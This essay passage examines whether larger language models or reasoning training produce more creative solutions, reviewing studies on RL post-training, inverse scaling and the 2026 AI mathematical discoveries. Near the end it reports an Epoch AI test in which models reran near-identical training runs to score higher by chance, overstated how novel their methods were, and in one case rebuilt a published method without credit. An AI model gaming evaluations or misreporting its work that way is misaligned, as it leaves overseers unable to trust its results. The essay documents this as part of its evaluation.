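|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 | 501 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 |
| Programming | 164 | 115 | 92 |

Anderson concludes that greater size reorganises legal reasoning and sorts programming into distinct strategies, but leaves science and mathematics largely unchanged. The measurements only partly support this. The figure 501 appears three times in the table, which suggests that the software stopped counting at 500. If so, the representation of mathematics could have changed greatly without affecting the result. The fall in law would still be real, but its size would be unknown.

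Part of a related result may also come from the measurement. Anderson divided each count by the typical count within a single answer, and the ratio for law fell from 9.82 to 0.98, which Anderson calls "untangling". Working backwards from the ratios gives 51 directions within a single answer for the 8B model in law, science and mathematics alike, which suggests another limit, at 50.

The programming set also had only 164 problems, whose hidden states can vary in at most 163 directions, so programming was bound to look compact compared with mathematics. Anderson took these counts at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they describe how the model represents a question rather than how it finds an answer.

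Comparing the hidden states at the start and end of each answer gives better evidence. Anderson measured how similar the direction of change was across problems, on a scale where 1 means identical. Between the 8B and 70B models, average similarity rose from 0.72 to 0.94 in law, by 0.15 in science and by 0.18 in programming, but hardly changed in mathematics. This supports the view that the two models differ more in some subjects than in others, although science, which looked unchanged in the earlier evidence, now appears to change too.

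Anderson's comparison doesn't establish that size is the cause, because the smaller model was Llama 3 and the larger one was Llama 3.1. Meta's test scores show that two releases of the same size can differ greatly. Anderson also didn't compare the accuracy or originality of the two models' answers, so more uniform changes in legal problems could mean greater expertise, more conventional answers or both.

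### From millions of parameters to hundreds of billions

Llama 3.1 405B has about 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest model that Schapiro and colleagues trained. Their trend from 1 million to 100 million parameters is weak evidence about models that large, and they list this among their study's limitations. Any part of the novelty trade-off that comes from the problem itself would remain at every size. Whether larger models could reduce the rest is unknown.

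The internal workings of small models may be a better guide to large ones than trends in their scores. Minegishi and colleagues put a similar analogy puzzle in the prompt of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In both models, the hidden states of corresponding symbols moved closer together in the later layers, and the probability of the right answer rose at about the same point. Llama models showed a similar pattern. But success depended heavily on the prompt's format. Gemma 2 2B gave the right answer a probability of 74% in one format and only 9% without the markers around the symbols.

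The difficulty with analogies at a width of 512 does not hold for all larger models. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues tested 35 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on connecting unrelated things. Asked for an analogy between a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 matched the barnacles on the whale's skin with the dust mites in the mattress's cover. It then invented a whale-grooming drone as the counterpart of a vacuum cleaner.

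The models scored 10 to 16 percentage points lower on blending two concepts into a new one than on associations and analogies. About one in five of their inventions shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same item. The study doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that models far larger than those trained from scratch can draw distant analogies and still produce ideas similar to each other's.

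Nagarajan and colleagues argue that failure on a minimal task guarantees failure on more complex ones. That is reasonable for a particular model and training method, but a larger model may succeed. Extrapolating from success on a minimal task is no safer, because real problems involve far more knowledge and their rules are much less regular.

Most of these experiments also require the model to answer without a chain of thought, which differs from current practice. Muşat's minimum applies to a single pass through the layers. A model that first writes "b = 3" can use that result in its next pass to find c. A small model that writes out intermediate steps may therefore be able to follow chains that would otherwise need more layers.

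## Does longer reasoning matter more than size?

If writing out steps can make up for missing layers, training a model to reason at length might substitute for adding parameters. On some tests of creativity, this training raises scores far more than increasing model size does. But larger models need less of it to learn to reason, and researchers disagree about whether the training enables a model to find new solutions or only makes the model more likely to produce ones it could already find. Larger models also do worse on some questions, and the proposed remedies include both shorter answers and more reasoning.

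### Is it the length that helps?

*What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivia questions, programming problems, story prompts and *MacGyver* problems. Each task has scores from 0 to 100 for usefulness, originality and surprise.

For trivia and code, usefulness is the share of correct answers, and originality depends on how many clearly different correct answers the model gives. Surprise is 100 × (1 − c), where c is the model's average stated confidence in its correct answers. A model that is right and says it is 95% sure therefore scores 5 for surprise. For stories and *MacGyver* problems, an AI judge rates all three qualities. These are the combined scores:

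| Model | Trivia | Code | Stories | *MacGyver* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.7 | 26.1 | 48.7 | 23.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.8 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 19.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.7 | 37.5 | 48.8 | 25.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.0 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 25.1 | 35.3 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 37.3 | 56.4 | 77.9 | 45.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 28.5 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 29.4 | 45.4 |
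| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 36.1 | 64.1 | 84.6 | 48.4 | 58.3 |

The paper prints an average of 40.2 for Qwen3 8B, but its four scores average 45.4.

The Qwen2.5 scores hardly change above 14B, partly because of how the test measures surprise. The 72B model answered 75.5% of the trivia questions correctly, against 66.7% for the 32B model, but it was also more confident, which lowered its surprise score from 16.2 to 6.7 and cancelled out the gain. Without the surprise scores for trivia and code, the 72B model would be slightly ahead, at 41.1 against 40.0.

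Reasoning made a much bigger difference than size. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer, scored 19 points higher than Qwen2.5 32B, while going from 7B to 72B in Qwen2.5 added only 3.4 points. Qwen3 8B also did better with its reasoning mode on. He and colleagues conclude that making a model's output longer seems to matter more than making the model larger.

The evidence suggests that reasoning helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of reasoning length from other factors. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5 32B differ in their post-training as well as in how long they reason. The two modes of Qwen3 8B make a better comparison, but they also differ in more than the number of tokens. A direct test would use models of several sizes and vary the limit on how much each can write before answering.

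Size also mattered among the reasoning models. Qwen3 235B scored 13 points more than Qwen3 8B, even though distillation had probably narrowed the gap. On the *MacGyver* problems, the 235B model scored 48.4 and the 8B model with reasoning scored 29.4, not much more than Qwen2.5 32B without reasoning. The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. A chain of thought did little for Qwen3 in *CreativityBench*, but reasoning mode helped when techniques were banned in *CreativeBench*.

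### How a model learns to reason

Developers teach models to reason mainly through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a problem several times, writing a chain of thought each time, and a program checks each final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Any chain of thought that leads to a right answer is reinforced, so nobody has to write out the correct reasoning.

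A common version of the algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. These are the values for groups of eight:

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
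|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

An attempt is reinforced most strongly when it is the only success in its group, so the algorithm can make a rare solution common. But the solution must first appear in a group. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

This favours larger models. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, a model fails all eight attempts 92% of the time. With a 10% chance, that falls to 43%, and the model can learn from many more of the problems.

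Unusual solutions also earn no extra reward. In the pool example, swimming down with the tongs and clamping the skimmer in the tongs earn the same reward if both pass the check. The model proposes swimming more often, so training reinforces it more often. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out another weakness, which is that every step in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the key insight gets no more credit than a pointless detour.

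### Larger models learn from less practice

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) applied this method to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B. They trained base and post-trained versions three times each on more than 50,000 maths problems, arranged from easy to hard, then tested the models on 500 other problems from the same collection.

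The share of wrong answers, L, followed a simple pattern:

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

Here N is the model's size, X is the amount of training data or compute, and E(N) sets the starting level. The slope k(N) measures how quickly the model learns. Doubling the data would cut the share of wrong answers by about 7% if k were 0.1 and by about 13% if k were 0.2.

The slope increased with size, so larger models started ahead and also improved faster. The researchers describe this increase by

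k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

where K is the highest possible slope and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. A model three times that size reaches three quarters of K, and one nine times that size reaches 90%. Gains in learning speed became noticeably smaller above 32B. With a limited amount of compute, the 32B model initially did better than the 72B model because the same compute paid for more training steps.

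This formula levels off whatever values of K and N₀ the researchers fit, and 72B is the only size above 32B. However, the formula they fitted to the models up to 32B predicted the 72B model's learning speed well, which supports the slowdown over this range. The formula also fitted Llama models from 1B to 70B. The largest Llama model reached about 50% accuracy and the largest Qwen model about 59%, so model family still mattered.

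A shortage of new problems mattered less than expected. With the total amount of training fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did little harm, but repeating it 100 times caused overfitting.

The improvement was also narrow. Training on maths helped with other maths tests, from school problems to competitions, but barely helped with programming or science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Faster learning in maths is therefore weak evidence that a large model will reason more creatively elsewhere. The study also measured only whether answers were correct, not whether the models found different methods.

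### New solutions or more reliable ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known challenge to this kind of training. It won a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to hundreds of attempts at each problem.

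The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This happened with Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, with Llama 3.1 8B, and in programming and picture problems as well as maths. On one set of maths problems, the original 32B model led by about nine points after 128 attempts.

An invented example with two problems shows how training can improve one result while harming the other:

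| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Problems solved within 256 attempts | almost certainly 2 | 1 |

In one of the real training runs, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

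Yue and colleagues argue that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. On a set of competition problems, the original models also solved nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the original 7B model was to write the trained model's answers, and found them about as likely as its own more typical answers. This check covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

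Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on the hardest school maths problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. Lower variety explains only part of the trained models' loss, because raising their temperature helped slightly but did not close the gap.

By contrast, a 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 solved more problems than the model it started from at every number of attempts. This fits the earlier concern that a small model's clever answer may come from its teacher. If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning makes better use of the range of solutions a model already has, but text prediction, distillation and possibly size determine that range.

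Other researchers soon disagreed. Some reported that longer, carefully controlled training extended a model's range, and others found gains when they counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) cites a paper arguing that models learn new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones, which would be a form of combinatorial creativity.

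In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to help models learn from the hardest problems. They gave five models of 7B or 8B parameters 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of what each model could solve. A stronger model then wrote solutions to ten problems that had taken slightly more than 32 attempts to solve and ten that lay just beyond the 256-attempt limit. The smaller models learned from these solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning, and the researchers repeated the process three times.

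On average, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 percentage points. Across the five models, the original model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. The new method solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases that the original models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

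This is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues than it seems. The method includes some distillation, and they had already found that distillation could add solutions. The main comparison also doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's examples.

The original models also scored suspiciously low. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B solved 9.2% of a set of competition-style maths problems with one attempt, whereas Meta reported 51.9% for the same model on the larger collection they came from. Something in the set-up, such as the prompt or a limit on answer length, may have held the models back. If so, training could raise their scores by teaching them to cope with the set-up instead of giving them new solutions.

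A later paper, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), accepts that ordinary training can reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts. It attributes the loss to training that commits the model too strongly to one approach on problems the original model solves only occasionally. The paper proposes a method that aims to protect these rare solutions, but does not claim that the method discovers new ones. In October 2026, *Self-Evolution Reasoner* still listed as a fundamental limitation that groups of attempts provide no signal when every attempt is wrong.

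Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new, which again depends on the number of attempts. If training raised a model's chance of finding a solution from one in a million to one in ten, the solution would look new over 256 attempts but not over ten million. Ordinary training is unlikely to make that jump directly, since such a solution would almost never appear in a group of eight attempts, but it might do so in stages if success on easier problems makes success on harder ones more likely. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary training on small models mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and sometimes loses rare ones. These experiments go no higher than 32B parameters, and they don't show that every form of reinforcement learning must have the same effect.

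### Do larger models write too much?

Hakim (2026) argues in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that large models often do worse when they write more, which we would not expect if reasoning helps. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 standard test problems in maths, science, reading and common sense. Larger models did better on 715 of these and smaller ones on 115. On those 115 problems, models of up to 10B parameters averaged 66.1%, while those of about 70B or more averaged 41.5%.

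Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with a limit on the length of their answers, such as 50 words in maths:

| | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Short answers | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

The small models' overall lead shrank by two thirds. The large models moved ahead only in school maths (13 problems) and in a set of science and technical questions (11 problems). Their lead in maths was 7.7 points, equivalent to one problem. In reading comprehension, the small models' lead grew slightly.

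The bigger difficulty is how Hakim chose the problems. Suppose a small and a large model are equally good, and each has an independent 80% chance of solving any of 100 problems. On average, the results would be:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 64 | 16 |
| Small model wrong | 16 | 4 |

If we keep only the 16 problems in the top right, the small model scores 100% and the large one 0%, a gap of 100 points between two equally good models. Now suppose we change the prompt in a way that affects which problems each model gets right but not how good it is overall. Both should score about 80% on the same 16 problems. The large model then gains about 80 points and the small one loses only about 20, even though the new prompt is no better.

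Hakim averaged over many models, which makes this effect smaller but doesn't change its direction. The effect could produce much of the original gap and much of the apparent benefit of short answers. Hakim argues that if length were not the cause, both groups' scores should have changed equally, but the example shows that this doesn't follow.

The study doesn't control for this. Its three additional checks test for signs that models had memorised the problems, which is a separate concern. A better study would choose the problems using one wording of the prompt and measure the gap using another, or choose them using half of the models and test the other half. It would also include a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for brevity, and apply the length limit to the 715 problems on which larger models did better.

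The comparison also mixes model families. DeepSeek 67B, one of the four large models in the experiment, scored only 8% to 35% on the selected problems, depending on the subject, while small Gemma models scored 78% to 85%. Larger Llama and Qwen models did tend to do worse than smaller ones from the same family, but the selection affects those figures too. Large models' answers to these problems averaged 202 tokens, against 127 for small models, so some large models may well make mistakes because they ramble. We can't tell from the experiment how much this lowers their accuracy.

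### Picture questions that larger models get wrong

*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) looked for inverse scaling more carefully. The researchers gave 29,386 questions about images to 19 models from four families, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. With reasoning modes switched off, they compared every pair of sizes within each family on each type of question. The larger model did better in 74.8% of these comparisons.

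The researchers counted a comparison as inverse scaling when it had at least 20 questions and the smaller model beat the larger one by at least five. They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. When they compared only the smallest and largest models in families with more than two sizes, they found nine cases in 666.

Luck could explain many of these cases. If two equally good models disagree on 20 questions, the smaller one will lead by at least five about 13% of the time. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same data to select the cases and test their significance, and they treat the tests as exploratory. Even before correcting for the number of comparisons, only 133 of the 375 cases passed the usual significance threshold.

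Some cases of smaller models beating larger ones are harder to dismiss. In a jigsaw task, Qwen3-VL 4B was right 84% of the time, 22 points more than the 32B model, and Molmo 2 4B beat the 8B model by 21 points. In all four families, larger models did worse on questions that require combining several views of a scene. The strongest cases of larger models doing worse persisted when the answer options were reordered. But the models in a family can also differ in training data and in the part that processes images, so the number of parameters may not be the cause.

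To see whether reasoning would help, the researchers asked both models in each case to think step by step. The larger models then got 43.5% of the questions right that only the smaller models had answered correctly before. The smaller model's typical lead fell from eight questions to none. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, and the larger model moved ahead in 101.

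Selection probably exaggerates this improvement too, because the larger models were retrying questions they had already missed. The smaller models also became less accurate in 251 of the 375 cases. Hakim asked for shorter answers and Saxena and colleagues asked for longer ones, yet both changes helped the larger models on questions chosen because those models had failed them. We would expect this if almost any change of prompt gave them another chance.

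### Do larger models hold back from answering?

A model can also do worse by declining to choose. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) used 204 logic problems, each with premises and a possible conclusion. They asked a model whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and separately whether its opposite did. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of letting it write an answer.

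The model counted as committed if its probability of "yes" was at least 60% for one of the two questions and at least 10 points higher than for the other. These are the results for the two families:

| | Committed to an answer | Right when committed | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.9% | 50.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.4% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.9% | 49.1% | 35.8% |
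| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6% | 53.8% | 34.4% |

In both families, the larger model gave a definite answer less often and was slightly less accurate overall. In 62 of the 204 problems, the premises don't determine an answer, so a model should not give a definite one. But the Qwen2.5 3B model gave no definite answer on more than 90% of the problems, whether or not they had one. Its 80% accuracy when it did give one is based on only 15 problems.

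Mohammad and Hasan conclude that the larger Qwen model learned to hedge instead of reasoning better. A simpler possibility is that it tends to answer "no". A model that answers "no" to both questions counts as uncommitted, even if it would have reached a firm answer by working through the premises. The Llama models come from different releases, and the paper identifies only the larger one as post-trained, so size may not explain the difference between them.

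Larger models aren't more cautious in every setting. In the escape-room version of *CreativityBench*, the larger Qwen3 models committed to an answer sooner, and in *MacGyver* the smallest Llama 2 model declared solvable problems impossible most often. Letting the models write out their reasoning before answering "yes" or "no" would help show whether the larger ones are more cautious about logic or just need more steps to reach a conclusion.

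## Do the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show that scale yields new solutions?

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Their solutions were new in human history, which is the stronger of Boden's two senses and one that puzzles with known answers can't test. But the discoveries say little about size, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' parameter counts and much else changed at the same time. These are the main results:

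| Month | Result | AI system | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Unreleased OpenAI model | Nine mathematicians verified and rewrote the proof |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | A short calculation, repeated in proof-checking software |
| October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | Computer-checkable proofs for about 45% of the papers |
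| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's Claude | Proof-checking software verified all 17 million lines |

### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some diagonals also have length 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives the example of a grid with spacing 1/5. Because 3² + 4² = 5², each point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 1 instead of four.

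With the best spacing, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n increases, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements that keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the exponent can be 1.014.

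Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, who verified the proof, explain the construction in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. We can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from more complicated systems, in which each number corresponds to a point in a space of many dimensions. Keeping only one coordinate of each point gives points in the plane. Some numbers in these systems have size 1 in every coordinate, so any two points that differ by one of them end up exactly one unit apart.

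Suppose that each extra dimension multiplies the number of points by 100 and the number of unit-distance pairs by 110 (values invented for this example). With f dimensions there are 100^f points and 110^f pairs, so

pairs = points^(log 110 / log 100) ≈ points^1.02

The exponent stays at 1.02 however large f becomes. The difficulty is finding number systems with more and more dimensions in which the multiplier for pairs stays larger than the multiplier for points. Number theorists already had the tools to build such systems, and some of those tools date from the 1960s.

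### Was the idea new?

According to Alon and colleagues, letting the number of dimensions grow was a novel part of the argument. A mathematician generalising Erdős's grid would more naturally choose one number system and take more and more points from it. Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's old bound in every number system, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered increasing the number of dimensions, but found the idea daunting.

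This is combinatorial creativity, since it connects existing tools from number theory to a problem in geometry. Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find it: a lot of time for the problem, a willingness to try disproving a conjecture that most experts believed, faith in other number systems, and knowledge of the relevant theory. Nobody had a reason to ask a team with the right expertise to look for a counterexample, but Melanie Matchett Wood thinks such a team would have found one.

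People chose the problem, but the model generated the mathematics of the original proof in one go. The mathematicians then simplified it. For example, Sawin saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used several. The mathematicians also found related ideas in earlier work that the AI's paper had not properly cited.

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find:

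difficulty ≈ 2^k + t

Here k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. The first term is 2^k because an expert without the hints could try every possible set of that length. Gowers guesses that k is fairly small for this proof. The hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to use number systems with more and more dimensions.

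If a small model needed ten more bits of hints than a large one, it would need about 1,000 times as many attempts to try all the possibilities. A larger model could therefore put a proof within practical reach, but so could a hint or a much longer search.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points very close together can have the same output. The conjecture was that such a map never gives two different points the same output, however far apart they are.

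Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The counterexample is a map in three variables whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions but remains open in two.

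The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why brute force was unlikely to find this map. About 1,300 terms in the determinant have to cancel, while a polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

A later explanation makes the result seem less surprising. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. Pairs that are close together still give different products, provided that the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root. The counterexample needs this behaviour in fewer dimensions, so the last step is to cut out a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verifies that such a slice exists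 but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. We can't tell from the formula alone whether the model used the idea about cubics or found the map another way. Tao's count makes a blind search implausible, but it doesn't rule out a search guided by some other structure.

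### The October papers and the Riemann proof

The October results show how much a developer can gain by trying many problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives the 45% figure for papers with checkable proofs.

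The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note and released it only as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the right statement and ran several independent checkers on it.

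The proof is correct, but it is harder to say which of its ideas are new. On the page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) offers a 265-page draft guide that reduces the argument to thirteen statements, but the guide doesn't yet prove any of them outright in ordinary mathematical language. Alpöge, a number theorist, guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz). An expert's guidance could supply many of Gowers's bits.

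### What else changed besides size?

OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance result as a general-purpose reasoning model without special training for mathematics. Besides the model's size, possible causes of the result include its reasoning training and the length of its search. Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, says it tried a vast array of ideas, mostly in search of a counterexample, before working methodically through the one that succeeded.

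After verifying the proof, OpenAI tested how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. Understanding AI reports that the internal model succeeded only about half the time even with the most computation. Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher, then found that the older, publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. We don't know how the two models compare in size.

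Tools also matter, because software that checks each step lets a model correct a mistake before building on it. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, so this showed sustained work more than a new solution. Anthropic also reports that in August, before the Riemann proof, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found another new result about the Riemann zeta function. Nothing published about the two attempts at the hypothesis shows how much of the later success came from a better model and how much from more guidance or time.

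Developers can also choose which successes to announce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

### Comparisons that come closer

A fairer test gives models a fixed set of problems and counts the failures. First Proof did this with ten research problems from mathematicians who had not published their solutions. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, the company believed at least five of its solutions were correct, after withdrawing its claim to a sixth. This result comes from one model of undisclosed size, so it doesn't show whether size matters.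 A developer could test that by running a small and a large model on the same problems.

Comparing commercial tiers may not isolate the effect of model size. GPT-5.6 has three tiers, Sol (the flagship), Terra and Luna (a lightweight model), and their sizes aren't public. The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in July 2026 that Sol had trained Luna. If so, Luna's ideas might come from Sol. A more expensive version also need not be larger. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model, with parallel computation when it answers.

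The evaluation organisation METR has tried a design that would suit the question better. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned people to work with Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The models come from different generations, so this doesn't isolate size, and speeding up a program may not require a new idea. But researchers could use the same random assignment with two model sizes from one open family.

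Evolutionary search offers another way to compare sizes. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, software scores the results, and the system builds on the best ones. Understanding AI reports that four mathematicians, including Tao, tried it on 67 problems and improved on the published results for some of them. These results reflect the performance of the whole system, which can make up for a weak model by generating many proposals.

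An invented example shows why the answer could depend on the problem. Suppose a large model costs nine times as much per proposal as a small one:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a proposal makes an easy improvement | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Easy improvements per 9,000 units of cost | 9 | 5 |
| Chance that a proposal makes a hard improvement | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
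| Hard improvements per 9,000 units of cost | 0.09 | 1 |

The small model makes more progress with the same computation until the search needs a hard improvement, at which point the search may get stuck. A comparison should therefore give both sizes the same total computation and record where each search stalls as well as its final score. Llama 3 8B did better than the 70B model on formal proofs with the same computation, but those problems were far easier than research problems.

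### Inventing a training method

Mathematics may make AI systems look more capable than they are, because they can check a proof or a counterexample exactly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of a messier kind of invention, run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable nor Sol had seen the SDPO paper.

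Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure was 15% after adjusting for time and excluding illegitimate improvements. Fable's figure was 2% in Owen's full report, and Owen and Bye describe its method as failing to improve performance. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their write-ups exaggerated how new their methods were.

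The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original method. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without crediting it, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when the researchers gave it the paper. The models therefore struggled to carry out an idea as well as to think of one. Similarly, hints only slightly improved the distilled Qwen models' scores on brainteasers.

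This is good evidence that these models could not reliably do such research alone in October 2026, but weaker evidence that they can't invent. The test has one target, and SDPO is a published success. The comparison leaves out the human researchers who tried to invent a training method and failed. Experiments in machine learning are also slow and noisy, so a good idea can look bad at first.

The test doesn't compare model sizes, since Sol and Fable come from different companies. But Fable 5 made almost no progress on it, even though the same model found the Jacobian counterexample, so size alone is a poor predictor of invention.

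### How strong is the case for scale?

The best argument for scale is that larger models know more. The unit distance proof needed number theory that few people working on the problem knew, and in the experiments with models trained from scratch, larger models stored facts and combined them more reliably. Small gains in accuracy also help with long proofs because every step has to be right, as in the ten-step puzzle. Larger Qwen2.5 models also learned faster from reinforcement learning, so size could be what makes reasoning training effective enough for research.

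However, every discovery also depended on something a developer can change without adding parameters, such as longer search, more problems or an expert's guidance. GPT-5.5 needed only a small hint to reproduce the unit distance result. Progress between generations doesn't always follow scale either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although training computation is only a rough guide to model size. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more than either, so scale may well have contributed to the strongest models of 2026.

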